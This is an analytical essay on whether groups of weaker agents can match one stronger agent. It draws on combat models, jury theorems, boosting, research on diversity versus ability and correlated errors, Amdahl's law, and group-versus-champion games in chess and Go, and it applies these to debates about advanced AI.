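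That difference may separate whole kinds of jobs. The economist Garett Jones divides the economy into an O-ring sector and a "foolproof" sector. Collins explains in *O-ring and foolproof sectors* that low skill in cleaning or gardening slows the work but does not destroy the result. A couple of less skilled workers can replace a skilled one in those jobs, but no number of them can in an O-ring job.

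### Combat

Steiner's types describe people working on a task, but weaker agents may also have to fight the stronger one directly. The British engineer Frederick Lanchester set out the mathematics of such fights at the start of the First World War. His *Aircraft in Warfare* (1916) contrasts ancient battles, where each soldier mostly faced one opponent, with modern ones, where many guns can fire at the same target.

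In a series of duels, the spare fighters on the larger side have to wait their turn. If a fighter on side A disables k opponents on average before falling, A fighters can match k × A opponents. This is the linear law, under which one fighter who is ten times as effective matches ten others. The law also holds when both sides fire blindly into an area, because a larger force then offers more targets. Let α be the effectiveness of each unit on side A and β that of each unit on side B. Losses per unit of time are

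dA/dt = −βAB and dB/dt = −αAB

Dividing one equation by the other gives dA/dB = β/α, so αA − βB stays constant throughout the battle. The side with the larger product of effectiveness and numbers wins.

With aimed fire, each unit picks out an enemy and hits at the same rate however many enemies there are, so a side's losses depend only on how many opponents are shooting at it:

dA/dt = −βB and dB/dt = −αA

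Dividing again gives αA dA = βB dB, and integrating gives a constant αA² − βB². This is the square law, under which a force's strength is its effectiveness times the square of its numbers. For one unit to match ten, α × 1² must equal β × 10², so the unit has to be 100 times as effective. It could, for example, hit ten times as often and be ten times as hard to disable.

Lanchester gives the example of a machine-gunner who does as much damage as sixteen riflemen in the same time. Under his square law, this gunner replaces only four riflemen. The enemy directs at the gunner the fire it would otherwise spread over four riflemen, so the gunner lasts a quarter as long as a rifleman would and does four times as much damage in total.

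These equations describe averages, and Lanchester noted that they become unreliable when few units are left. For one fighter against ten, we can calculate the odds directly if we assume that hits come at random and a single hit disables anyone. A fighter 100 times as effective as each opponent beats ten shooting together 59% of the time, and 76 times is enough for even odds. If the ten come one at a time, even odds require the fighter to be only about 14 times as effective. Fighting all ten at once is still much harder than fighting them in turn, but the gap is smaller than under Lanchester's laws, which give 100 times and 10 times.

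Numbers count this heavily under the square law only if the larger side fights together. An army of 50,000 is an even match for armies of 40,000 and 30,000 if it fights them one after the other, because 50,000² = 40,000² + 30,000². If the two smaller armies join first, they have almost twice its strength, so coordination can matter more than a large difference in weapons.

The larger side may also be able to choose which law applies. Lanchester imagined 100 machine-gunners facing 1,200 riflemen. At long range, where both sides can only fire into an area, each gunner is worth sixteen riflemen and the gunners win. If the riflemen advance until they can aim at individuals, each gunner is worth only four, so the 100 gunners equal 400 riflemen. The riflemen would then win even if half of them died on the way, because 600 would remain.

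Battle records support these laws only weakly. According to Stymfal (2022), a 1954 study confirmed the square law with data from Iwo Jima, and analysts have since used that law as the default for large modern battles. But *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (1998) found that neither law fitted that campaign. *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes* (Lucas and Turkes, 2004) used daily data from both battles and found that no basic version of the laws fitted well or consistently did better than the others.

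Lanchester expected air combat to follow the square law closely, because aircraft can attack from every direction. *Concentration and Asymmetry in Air Combat* examined several air campaigns and found that it doesn't. Attack and defence differed in a way his equations leave out, and outnumbered defenders did better when they dispersed. The laws are therefore a poor way to calculate a real multiplier, but they help explain why it changes with the conditions of a fight.

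Experiments with ants support that more modest use. *Complex battlefields favor strong soldiers over large armies in social animal warfare* (2023) compared small armies of strong fighters with large armies of weak ones, first in simulated battles and then with real ants. The small armies did better in complex terrain than in the open. CSIRO's *Ant wars* attributes this to large armies finding it harder to surround their opponents in tunnels or on difficult ground.

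The larger group still wins most fights between animal groups, according to the review in *Coordination costs may counteract the positive effects of a larger group size*. Vervet monkeys are one of the few exceptions. Their larger groups spread out more, and more spread-out groups are less likely to win.

### Many chimpanzees against one human

How many chimpanzees one human is worth depends on the task. This complicates the familiar argument that advanced AI will be to humans what humans are to chimpanzees, whose numbers would not help them. A few chimpanzees would be enough to beat a human in a tug of war. In an unarmed fight on open ground, numbers would matter a lot because the chimpanzees could attack together. But even a million chimpanzees could not solve a problem in linear algebra.

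Humanity's actual achievements, such as landing on the Moon, are harder to use as evidence because there are far more humans than chimpanzees, and humans communicate far better. Yudkowsky treats this as a problem of dividing the credit, since the more of the human lead we attribute to numbers and writing, the less we can attribute to better brains. This is a serious objection to the chimpanzee argument, because on this view much of the human lead comes from having more individuals.

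One reply is that having many agents who communicate is useless without enough individual intelligence. Yudkowsky suggests that chimpanzees would probably not understand linear algebra in a million years, even if a machine could copy skills directly from one chimpanzee's brain to another's. But individual intelligence isn't enough either, since no single human brain could have discovered electricity and put it to use without knowledge that other people had passed on.

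The disagreement is then about whether a gain of this kind can happen again. Vinding (2020) argues in *Chimps, Humans, and AI* that it can't. He describes the difference in understanding and technology between humans and chimpanzees as a step from zero to one, which came with symbolic language and cumulative culture. Yudkowsky works through a version of this view in which going from passing on nothing to passing on 1% of what one learns matters more than all later improvements. In that case, a thousand agents that pass on 1% might outdo a hundred million that pass on nothing, but a thousand that pass on everything could still lose to a hundred million that pass on only 1%.

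Yudkowsky doubts that humans have already made most of the possible gains. He argues that the printing press seemed to bring larger gains than speech or writing had, which would be odd if speech was the decisive step. AI systems might also copy whole skills from one another, which humans cannot do. He accepts that humans crossed important thresholds but thinks it very unlikely that no big ones remain. Neither he nor Vinding can settle this from the history of one species.

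The thought experiment also assumes that a million chimpanzees could work together, which is an ability they lack. According to *Human group size puzzle*, chimpanzee groups reach at most about 200 even during violent conflicts, and only some of the members fight. The lone human has learned from other people, and a human who had grown up without language or teaching would be a much weaker opponent.

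Two AI models of slightly different ability can both read, write and build on what other agents have found, so copies of the weaker model can pool their work in ways that chimpanzees cannot. The comparison with chimpanzees therefore applies only to tasks that require an idea none of those copies can form, however they share the work.

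## What a group can pool and what it loses

Agents that pool their judgments can be right far more often than any of them is alone, even if each is only slightly better than a coin toss. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published the first theorem of this kind in 1785. He considered a question with two possible answers and assumed that every voter is right with the same probability p, that p is above one half, and that the voters' errors are independent. If the number of voters, N, is odd, the majority is right with probability

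P = Σ C(N, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(N − k), summed over every k above N/2

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose the k voters who are right. As N grows, P rises towards certainty, for the same reason that a biased coin shows its bias more reliably the more often someone tosses it.

If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority vote of 11 is right 75% of the time, and a majority vote of 101 is right about 98% of the time. The effect reverses when voters are worse than chance. If each is right 40% of the time, a majority vote of 101 is right only about 2% of the time.

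Condorcet's theorem counts against premise 2, that adding weaker agents does not close the gap. A majority vote needs only about 40 independent voters, each right 60% of the time, to match an agent that is right 90% of the time. But the number needed grows quickly as the voters get less accurate, reaching about 4,100 at 51% accuracy.

Boosting, a method from machine learning, reaches a similar result without requiring independent errors. In 1990 Robert Schapire proved that any learning method that reliably does slightly better than chance can be used to build one as accurate as desired. AdaBoost, which he later developed with Yoav Freund, starts by training a simple classifier on labelled examples. It then gives more weight to the examples that this classifier got wrong, trains another on the reweighted set, and repeats. The final answer is a vote in which the more accurate classifiers count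 for more.

If every classifier beats chance by at least γ on the weighted examples it was trained on, the vote's error rate on the original examples is at most exp(−2γ²T) after T rounds. Classifiers that are right 60% of the time have a γ of 0.1, so about 230 of them bring the error to 1% or less.

The guarantee holds only if someone knows the right answers to the training examples and each round produces a classifier that beats chance on the examples earlier ones got wrong. If all the available classifiers fail on the same examples, boosting soon puts most of the weight on those examples and gets stuck. Boosting also puts more and more weight on mislabelled examples. A low error rate on the training examples does not guarantee a low one on new cases. Boosting depends on training weak agents to make up for each other's errors, so it does little for someone who has a thousand finished copies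 of the same agent.

### Diversity against ability

Members of a group can also improve each other's answers instead of just voting on them. Lu Hong and Scott Page argued in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004) that variety can then matter more than individual skill. They reported that a team picked at random from a diverse population did better than a team of that population's best individual performers.

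Part of their evidence was a computer simulation. Grim, Singer and colleagues repeated it in *Wisdom of Crowds, Wisdom of the Few*. The simulation has a ring of 2,000 points, each with a random value from 1 to 100, where higher values stand for better answers. Each agent has three jump lengths between 1 and 12. It tries them in turn and moves whenever a jump would land on a higher value. When it gets stuck, the next member of the team continues from the same point. Teams of nine randomly chosen agents reached an average value of 94.8, while teams of the nine best agents reached 92.5, and the random team won 97.6% of the 1,000 runs. The best agents on any one ring tend to share the same few jump lengths, so they get stuck in the same places.

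Hong and Page also proved that, under four assumptions, a large enough random team will beat an equally large team of the best performers from a much larger pool. The assumptions are that no agent ever makes an answer worse; that no agent always finds the best answer alone; that wherever one agent gets stuck short of the best answer, some other agent can improve on it; and that one agent is better than all the rest.

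The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, objected that the theorem does little more than restate its assumptions. Suppose there are six kinds of agent, one for each face of a die. Fifty throws will almost certainly produce a team with all six kinds. If we throw the die 10,000 times and keep the best fifty agents, we get fifty copies of the best kind. The random team has to win because the assumptions already imply that all six kinds together always succeed and that fifty copies of one agent do no better than one copy. Thompson concluded that the theorem doesn't apply to hiring, because a firm's applicant pool doesn't contain many identical copies of each person.

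She also tested whether diversity explains the simulation's result. Teams chosen to be as diverse as possible, by Hong and Page's measure, did worse than the median of 200 random teams, so she credited randomness instead. The philosopher Daniel Singer defended the diversity explanation in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* and argued that researchers need to be clearer about how they measure diversity. Another reply, *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, rejects Thompson's mathematical criticisms as "incorrect, misleading, or irrelevant" to the theorem's validity, but acknowledges considerable value in her point about randomisation.

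The more damaging criticism is that the simulation hardly tests ability. Grim and colleagues point out that an agent that does best on one random ring will probably do badly on another, so the "best" agents are just the luckiest. When they made neighbouring points more alike, which lets skill carry over from one problem to the next, teams of the best agents beat random teams. Random teams won again when the agents had a wider range of jump lengths. When members searched at the same time instead of taking turns, mixed teams of experts and random agents did well.

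Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022), in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, accept the proof but think it makes only the weak claim that such teams exist, which offers no guidance for any real group. They also found that in nearly half of the simulation's runs, the random team's members had all twelve jump lengths between them, so the team could try everything. In their own version, which includes a structured path that the right skills can climb, teams chosen for ability did better when teams were small and the path was simple, while random teams did slightly better when teams were large and the path was complex.

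Experiments with people and animals show a similar split. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* reports that earlier research found diversity matters more when a group estimates a quantity, and ability matters more on difficult technical or mathematical problems. The best-supported reading of Hong and Page is therefore that a group benefits from members who get stuck in different places, provided they can tell when one of them has found something better.

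Singer has since extended the argument to AI. In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) expect deep breakthroughs to come from diverse groups of AI agents rather than a single superintelligent one. Such groups would explore more possible solutions, could let some members pursue unlikely ideas while others stay careful, and would be slower to settle on a wrong answer. For decades, most researchers blamed peptic ulcers on stomach acid, partly because one influential study seemed to rule out bacteria. A few dissenters held on to the bacterial theory, which turned out to be right.

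Not every group of AI agents would be varied enough to qualify. Singer and Garzino Demo say that a model criticising its own work has the same training gaps as critic and as author. Running copies with more randomness in their output, or with different instructions, helps somewhat. They expect the most variety from models with different training data and designs.

Their historical cases show that rival approaches can be valuable, but none compares a diverse group with one clearly better researcher. The argument also doesn't favour weaker agents in particular, because whoever owns the strongest model can run it with varied instructions and add a few different models to the team. So diversity may justify building groups without giving a reason to expect the weaker side to win.

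### Shared errors

All these results depend on members making different mistakes, but in ordinary groups those mistakes are far from independent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), even a secret ballot does not make votes independent in the way Condorcet's theorem requires. Jurors who never speak to each other have still heard the same witnesses, and may share the same assumptions or have sat in the same hot room. If one of them is wrong, the others are more likely to be wrong too.

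For estimates that a group averages, a simple formula gives the cost. Let each estimate have variance σ², and let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two members, with 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones. The average of N estimates then has variance σ² × (1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N. The average of n independent estimates has variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number, which is the number of fully independent agents that would be as accurate as the group:

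effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

With 30 agents and a ρ of 0.3, the effective number is 30/9.7, or about 3. As N grows, it approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it.

| Correlation of errors (ρ) | 10 agents | 30 agents | 1,000 agents | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 30 | 1,000 | None |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 23 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 7.7 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |

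This limit makes the strongest form of premise 2 true for a large class of tasks. Four independent agents can match one whose errors are half as large, but if the agents' errors have a correlation of 0.3, no number of them can do better than 3.3 independent agents. The better agent beats a group of any size once its typical error is less than √ρ times theirs, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. When ρ is 0.3, its errors must be about 45% smaller, which is a substantial but not enormous lead. If ρ were only 0.01, they would have to be a tenth as large.

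Majority voting has a similar ceiling. Suppose 80% of questions are straightforward and each voter gets 67.5% of them right, while the other 20% are misleading and each voter gets only 30% of them right. Each voter is then right 60% of the time overall. If their errors were independent, a majority vote of 101 such voters would be right 98% of the time. Instead, the group gets nearly all of the straightforward questions right and nearly all of the misleading ones wrong, so it scores 80%. A million voters would also score 80%, and a single agent that is right 90% of the time would beat either group. The correlation between two voters' errors here is only about 0.09, so a group's accuracy can have a low ceiling even when its members' errors look nearly independent.

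The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that a group "cannot beat the facts" that its members share. A thousand doctors who all study the same blurred scan are mostly limited by the same blur, so a second scan might help them more than another thousand doctors. For language models, ρ needs to be measured because different developers train on much of the same text.

### Steps that have to wait

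Even agents who never make mistakes can't always share a job. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that the part of a job that workers can't divide limits how much extra workers can speed it up. If they can divide a share p of the work and there are s workers, the job gets faster by a factor of

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If 95% of a task can be divided among workers, ten workers finish about 6.9 times as fast as one, a hundred finish 16.8 times as fast, and no number of workers can finish more than 20 times as fast. If only half of the task can be divided, the limit is twice as fast.

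A worker who is faster at everything also speeds up the part of the job that can't be divided. When p = 0.5, a worker 1.5 times as fast as the others matches three of them, one 1.9 times as fast matches 19, and one twice as fast beats any finite number. When p = 0.95, a worker 1.9 times as fast matches only about two.

Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues found in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) that Amdahl's law also gives a reasonable upper bound for small teams of language models. The law leaves out coordination overhead, so a real team will usually do worse than the law predicts.

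Yudkowsky argues that time is valuable mostly because it lets events happen one after another, which he calls serial causal depth. Nobody could have invented the jet plane at the same time as the internal combustion engine. If people had made one remark every five seconds for 150,000 years, they would have made about a trillion remarks. A single computer processor from 2013 could run about a hundred times as many steps in a day, each depending on the one before. Each step is much simpler than a remark, so this comparison doesn't measure how much thinking a computer does, but it does show that a fast machine could follow a much longer chain of reasoning than a human group could in the same time.

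Faster thinking helps only so much, because some chains of work include steps in the physical world. Yudkowsky concedes that doubling every astronomer's thinking speed might achieve little, because they would still have to wait for telescope time. In many other fields, laboratories close at night so that the researchers can sleep, which suggests that thinking is the bottleneck. A faster agent would probably gain most in mathematics and programming, where it rarely has to wait for an experiment.

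### The cost of communication

Mieczkowski and colleagues open with a warning from the software engineer Fred Brooks: "Adding manpower to a late software project, makes it later." New people need training from colleagues who are already behind, and everyone has more people to keep informed. The number of pairs rises from 10 in a team of five to 1,225 in a team of fifty.

Suppose each member of a team spends 1% of the working day keeping in touch with each of the others. A team of N then does as much work as N × (1 − 0.01 × (N − 1)) people who spend no time communicating. Ten members do the work of 9.1, and fifty do the work of 25.5. After that the total falls, and it reaches zero at 101 members, who spend the whole day keeping in touch. Real organisations avoid this by dividing into units that communicate through a few people. But those people can lose or distort messages, and one slow manager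 can hold up everyone else.

Communication can also remove the variety that makes a group useful. People who hear an early opinion may adopt it, which raises ρ, but people who work separately can't build on each other's ideas. *Comparing Groups of Independent Solvers and Transmission Chains* (Yahosseini and Moussaïd, 2020) compared two arrangements. In one, people worked separately and the best solution was chosen afterwards. In the other, each person improved on the previous person's solution. Which did better depended on the members' skill and the problem's complexity.

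### Deferring to the member who knows best

A group may contain someone who knows the answer and still get it wrong. Suppose one member is right 90% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time, all independently. If they decide by majority vote, they are right only 79% of the time, so the expert would do better alone. The group needs more than 30 members at 60% before its majority vote is as reliable as the expert.

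The problem here is that all votes count equally, although the expert's opinion carries odds of 9 to 1 and each of the others' carries odds of only 1.5 to 1. When opinions are independent, their odds multiply, so five people who disagree with the expert have combined odds of 7.6 to 1, and six have 11.4 to 1. The group should therefore overrule the expert only if, among the other members, opponents outnumber supporters by at least six. To apply this rule, the members have to know how reliable each of them is.

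People often misjudge how much weight to give each other's opinions. In 2010, Bahador Bahrami and colleagues tested pairs of people on a visual task and let them discuss their disagreements. Pairs whose members were similarly good at the task usually did better than their better member, while badly matched pairs did worse. The model that fitted the results predicts that a pair beats its better member only if the other is at least about 40% as sensitive. In 2015, Ali Mahmoodi and colleagues found that in Denmark, Iran and China, the better member of a pair gave the partner's opinion too much weight and the worse member gave it too little, which they called an equality bias. The bias persisted even when the pairs saw a running record of who had been right.

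Groups also neglect knowledge that only one member has. Garold Stasser and William Titus (1985) asked groups of students to choose among three candidates for a student office. More than 80% of the groups chose the best candidate when every member had all the information, but fewer than a quarter did when the researchers divided the same information among the members. The groups mostly discussed what everyone already knew.

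Groups have done much better in other experiments. Patrick Laughlin and colleagues reported in 2006 that groups of three to five people broke a code that replaced numbers with letters in fewer attempts than the best of the same number of people working alone. In such a puzzle, a member who sees the answer can prove it to the others, so nobody has to judge who the expert is. *The more the merrier?* found that larger groups may do worse on complex problems whose answers are hard to demonstrate, even when the members don't interact. A good verifier therefore solves much of the problem of deference, which hurts groups most in matters of judgment.

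### Which limits are peculiar to humans

Some of these limits come from the task, and others from the way people are. James Evans and his colleagues are optimistic about groups of AI agents, and *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026) suggests that the explosion has already begun, partly in the debates that reasoning models hold with themselves. In *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*, the network scientist Petter Holme replies that human groups also show plenty of collective stupidity, which might cancel out their collective intelligence. He distrusts arguments from human society to AI in either direction, which is a good reason to consider each limit separately.

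Steps that must happen in order will delay any group, but it is less clear how much of the delay in human research comes from such steps. Yudkowsky thinks science gains much more from an extra decade than from extra scientists. If that is because each discovery depends on earlier ones, large groups of AI agents will face the same delay. But he suspects most of the delay comes from human institutions and habits. For example, old scientists may cling to old theories, and funding bodies may back the wrong people. He admits that the sociology of science is not his field.

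Interpersonal friction is more plausibly specific to humans. Singer and Garzino Demo expect AI groups to avoid it, and expect their coordination overhead to be manageable and often negligible. That seems too optimistic about present systems. Mieczkowski and colleagues point out that agents built on language models still coordinate by sending messages, and that they can overwrite each other's work or agree with each other too readily. They can also fail to defer to the agent that is right, even though they have no careers to protect.

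The clearest advantage of AI agents is their ability to share skills exactly. A human expert needs years to train a successor, who may never be as good. Yudkowsky notes that people must put their thoughts into words and listeners must then rebuild those thoughts, which duplicates a lot of work. The owner of a group of AI agents can avoid both problems by copying the best agent and deleting the rest.

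Copying an agent also copies its errors. Thompson jokes that ten copies of an algorithm told to paint a house will paint the same wall ten times. The owner can solve this by assigning each copy a different wall, so copies are excellent for work that can be divided, but they are much less useful for checking each other. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) attributes the success of human organisations mainly to parallel work and to the variety that comes from specialisation. It leaves open whether identical language models with different instructions can achieve the same gains.

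Whether a group gains from replacing its other agents with copies of its best one depends on how much better that agent is. Nine independent agents that are each right 60% of the time reach 73% by majority vote. If one of them is right 70% of the time and the owner replaces the others with copies of it, the group's accuracy falls to 70%, because all nine now make the same mistakes. If the best agent is right 90% of the time, copying it raises the group's accuracy to 90%. The owner of a much better model can copy it too, so copying gives the weaker side an advantage over human teams but not over that owner.

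## One player against an organised group in chess and Go

A few contests between one player and an organised group are a direct but rough test of premise 2, that adding weaker agents does not close the gap in results. The best documented is Kasparov's 1999 game against such a group. His opponents could not copy the best player among them, so they had to settle each move by argument and a vote. They came within one bad move of a draw.

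| Year | Game | Single player | Group | How the group chose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Chess | Anatoly Karpov | Internet voters | Vote | Karpov won easily |
| 1999 | Chess | Garry Kasparov | Over 50,000 people | Vote, with four young advisers | Kasparov won in 62 moves |
| 2002 | Chess | Magnus Carlsen, aged 11 | A Norwegian online newspaper's readers | Vote | Draw in 31 moves |
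| 2017 | Go | AlphaGo, a program | Five world champions | Discussion | AlphaGo won in 254 moves |
| 2024 | Chess | Viswanathan Anand | About 70,000 people | Vote | Anand won |
| 2025 | Chess960 | Magnus Carlsen | About 143,000 people | Vote, with five coaches | Draw in 32 moves |

### How the voters kept up with Kasparov

In the 1999 game, each side had 24 hours per move. Anyone could vote on the World Team's move, and the team played the move with the most votes. Microsoft, which sponsored the game, reported more than 5,000 voters on a typical move. It also appointed four teenage chess stars, all much weaker than Kasparov, to recommend moves.

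Many of the voters were poor players. The physicist Michael Nielsen, who studied the game as an example of mass collaboration, notes that 2.4% of the votes on one turn were for illegal moves. Moves that experts considered obviously bad sometimes got as much as 10% of the vote.

These votes did little harm because they were scattered, as a chess player pointed out in a comment on Nielsen's essay. A typical position has about 30 legal moves. If half the voters choose among them at random, each move gets less than 2% of the total vote. If the other half split evenly between two good moves that experts have recommended, each of those gets another 25%, and one of them wins easily. Bad votes matter only when many voters choose the same tempting mistake.

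That explains how the team avoided playing like its average member, but not how it played better than its advisers. Nielsen gives much of the credit to Irina Krush, a 15-year-old adviser who was not the strongest of the four. Most of the experts ignored the team's public forum, but Krush read it, picked out the best ideas, and discussed them with a network of strong players that came to include Russian grandmasters. She also published an analysis tree, a branching record of possible moves and replies with the arguments for and against each. The tree kept people from re-examining ideas already refuted and gave voters a reason to trust her recommendations.

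On move 10 Krush suggested a move that nobody had played in a recorded game, and Kasparov later called it "a great move". From then until move 50, the World Team played her recommendation every time, even when the other three advisers disagreed. Kasparov would normally have beaten Krush easily, but he said he had put more energy into this game than into any other in his career. Most of her contribution depended on having a forum full of ideas to sift.

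The voters had learned to follow Krush, so they also repeated her errors, and one of these lost the team a game it could have drawn. Computer analysis has since proved that the position after move 50 was a draw with correct play. The team made its losing mistake on move 54, when it followed Krush's advice to push a pawn. The other three advisers had recommended moves that would have held the draw. Kenneth Regan, who was exchanging analysis with Krush at the time, admits in another comment on Nielsen's essay that he originally suggested the losing move.

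Karpov had easily beaten an earlier internet team that was much less organised. The contrast suggests that coordination made a large difference, but we can't tell how large from two games against different champions.

### Yudkowsky's argument and his correction

Yudkowsky took the game as evidence that human minds scale poorly in groups. He estimated that the 5,000 voters on a typical move together had about 10^18 synapses, the connections between brain cells, while Kasparov had about 10^14. If thinking power added up, Kasparov should have had no chance. Yudkowsky attributed the team's defeat partly to the need to communicate in words. He conceded that most of the voters were too weak to contribute much, and that the team still played far better than its best member would have alone.

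He later added a footnote saying that Kasparov had been reading the team's forum during the game, which "weakens the degree of evidence substantially". Kasparov admitted this afterwards and said he had used it to his advantage. He could see which replies his opponents feared and which of their ideas they had already refuted, while they could not see his analysis.

Kasparov also had advice from other strong players and from chess programs, including Deep Junior. The World Team used programs too, and Kasparov thought it had probably gone wrong at one point by relying on them too heavily. Programs were then weaker than the best humans and played the final endgame badly, so their help did not decide the contest as it would today. Most later internet games of this kind have let both sides use superhuman programs, so those games are nearly useless for comparing people.

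The synapse count is also misleading because most of those 5,000 brains were not working on the game. One voter recalled that by move 18 he had almost stopped reading the other advisers, since he knew Krush's move would win the vote. A team of Kasparov and twenty novices who do whatever he suggests is as strong as Kasparov, however low its average strength. Probably a few dozen people supplied useful analysis in 1999. If so, a few dozen people of mixed ability nearly drew with a champion who could read their notes, which is a respectable result for the group.

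### The later games and their draws

Carlsen's 2025 game used Chess960, which shuffles the pieces behind the pawns so that memorised openings are little use. In *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*, TarjeiJS reported 508,000 votes over 32 moves and six weeks. That is about 16,000 votes a move, so only about one player in nine voted on a typical turn.

The team nearly lost a piece on move five, when 35% of its voters chose a tempting blunder and the better move won by only 700 votes. After that, its members organised their discussion around spotting such mistakes in advance. One coach said they kept asking how Carlsen would win if they didn't collapse. Carlsen thought he had stood slightly better early on, but said the team then "didn't give me a single chance".

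A team can get a draw like this by playing safely, even if it is weaker than its opponent. The team also had five coaches available, one of them a grandmaster. An ordinary phone could run a program far stronger than Carlsen, and there was more than a day for each pair of moves, so nobody could be sure that every idea on the forum came from a person.

A single game is weak evidence of strength. Suppose that when the sides are equal, half of games are drawn and each side wins 25%. With a 200-point rating lead, the single player would win about 60% and draw 32%. The lead makes a win 2.4 times as likely and reduces the chance of a draw by a factor of about 1.6. If we treat the games of 1999, 2024 and 2025 as three tests of the same lead, the two wins and a draw favour a 200-point lead over equality by less than 4 to 1. This ratio doesn't yet allow for the forum, the coaches and the computers.

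### Five champions against AlphaGo

Unlike the World Team, the team of five Go champions that played Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo in Wuzhen, China, had no weak players. Zhou Ruiyang, Tang Weixing, Mi Yuting, Shi Yue and Chen Yaoye could talk freely throughout the game. According to the International Go Federation's *Go summit in Wuzhen to keep going*, they never had a real chance, and playing as a group put more pressure on them.

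AlphaGo was more than slightly better than its opponents. It also beat Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, in all three of their games that week. Hassabis and Silver (2017) explain in *AlphaGo's next move* that it had played millions of games against itself since its match with the champion Lee Sedol a year earlier. When Shi Yue, one of the five, saw some of those games, he said that they were "like nothing I've ever seen before". If none of the five champions understood such play, consulting one another would not have supplied that understanding.

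In the second game of AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, a commentator at first took AlphaGo's 37th move for a mistake, but it turned out to be close to decisive. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, argues that a group of human players would almost certainly have rejected the move even if one of them had suggested it. Such a group cannot verify moves that are too far above its own level.

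Miles also claims that a team of reasonably good players sharing control of one army in the video game StarCraft would lose to a single very good player, but he gives no match results. The claim is plausible for overall strategy, where somebody has to settle on one plan, but less so for the rest of the game, because one player could manage the economy while another fought.

### How much material a skill gap is worth

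Handicap games, or "odds" games, compare skill with resources rather than with the number of players. The stronger side starts without some of its pieces, and the players look for the handicap that makes the contest even. The blogger titotal played such games against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*. He estimated his own rating at about 1100 and Stockfish's at about 3549, which by the Elo formula gave him roughly one chance in a million in a normal game.

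titotal won nine out of ten games against Stockfish when it played without its queen, and two out of four when it played without its two bishops. When it played without one rook, he needed about 50 games to get his first win. A rook is usually counted as worth only one point less than two bishops, but it starts in the corner and does little until late in the game. titotal often lost his advantage before his extra rook came into play.

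He tried to avoid blunders and exchange pieces whenever possible. At queen odds, he began with 39 points of material against 30, a 30% advantage. If each side then lost its knights and bishops, he would have 27 points against 18, a 50% advantage, and Stockfish would have fewer pieces left to set traps with.

titotal aimed the experiment at another of Miles's arguments, that an amateur "cannot expect to win against a superior opponent" and that humans facing a superior AI are in the same position. The queen-odds games refute the general claim, since an amateur with enough extra material did beat a vastly superior opponent. They don't show how large an advantage humans would need outside chess, as titotal acknowledges, because the real world has hidden information and room for new inventions.

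They also underestimate what skill is worth in chess itself. Stockfish's developers did not design it to start a queen down. Volunteers working with another program, Leela Chess Zero, have trained versions specifically for handicap games, partly by having them play networks that imitate human players. The results have been startling:

| Handicap | Opponent | Speed | Points, Leela to humans |
|---|---|---|---|
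| Knight | Hikaru Nakamura | Blitz | 14 to 2 |
| Rook | Hikaru Nakamura | Blitz | 9.5 to 4.5 |
| Rook | Grandmasters in the world top 50 | Blitz | 44.5 to 14.5 |
| Rook | Club players and masters, average rating 2166 | Classical | 22 to 9 |
| Queen for a knight | Jeffery Xiong | Blitz | 14 to 20 |

In blitz, each player has only a few minutes for the whole game. Grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who runs these bots, reported Nakamura's knight-odds score in a forum post that Father (2025) quotes. Other top-50 players had scored only 4% in 80 games against the same version. A post by Father (2025) in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* includes Kaufman's account of the rook-odds match.

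The latest challenge, described in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), offered $300 to the first strong titled player to come out ahead over 30 games when Leela gave up its queen for a knight. Several grandmasters tried, and only Xiong succeeded, after a losing first day. Leela often steered toward blocked positions where opponents found it hard to make progress without giving material back.

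Online records like these probably overstate the program's strength. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that people who start winning stop playing or choose a harder handicap, while those who keep losing play on out of curiosity. People also tend to copy Leela's fast pace, and may resign early because the games are unrated.

The classical games in the table avoid most of these problems. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes a tournament at a chess club, with prize money and precautions against cheating, where the human players had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move. Leela played at blitz speed, in up to 12 games at once, and won 18 of the 31 games it started without a rook. Everyone who beat it had an accuracy score of at least 97%, as measured by Stockfish, and some people lost with scores above 90%.

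More time helped the humans a great deal. At rook odds, Leela performed like a player rated 2909 in blitz but only 2321 at the longer time limit. Kaufman estimates that in classical chess, Leela would be evenly matched with a player rated about 2400 at rook odds and about 2600 at knight odds. Knight odds had been harder for Leela before an upgrade in February 2025. In January 2025, the grandmaster Joel Benjamin was leading it 4 to 3 in a classical match with one game left, according to a post by Kaufman quoted in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025).

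Handicap games measure how far superior skill can make up for inferior resources. They don't measure how well several weaker players could combine their skill, because an extra knight, unlike an extra player, does no thinking.

### Slight leads and overwhelming ones

Most of these handicaps offset enormous gaps in skill, but Kaufman's estimates suggest that a very small advantage in material can offset a slight gap. As titotal quotes him, a knight is worth about 1,000 rating points when the weaker player is an international master, the rank below grandmaster, and about 600 when the weaker player is rated 1800. For an average eight-year-old it may be worth only 50, because children often lose pieces by accident. Kaufman values a knight at about three pawns, so if the value scales evenly, about a third of a pawn would cancel a 100-point lead among masters, and half a pawn would cancel it at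 1800.

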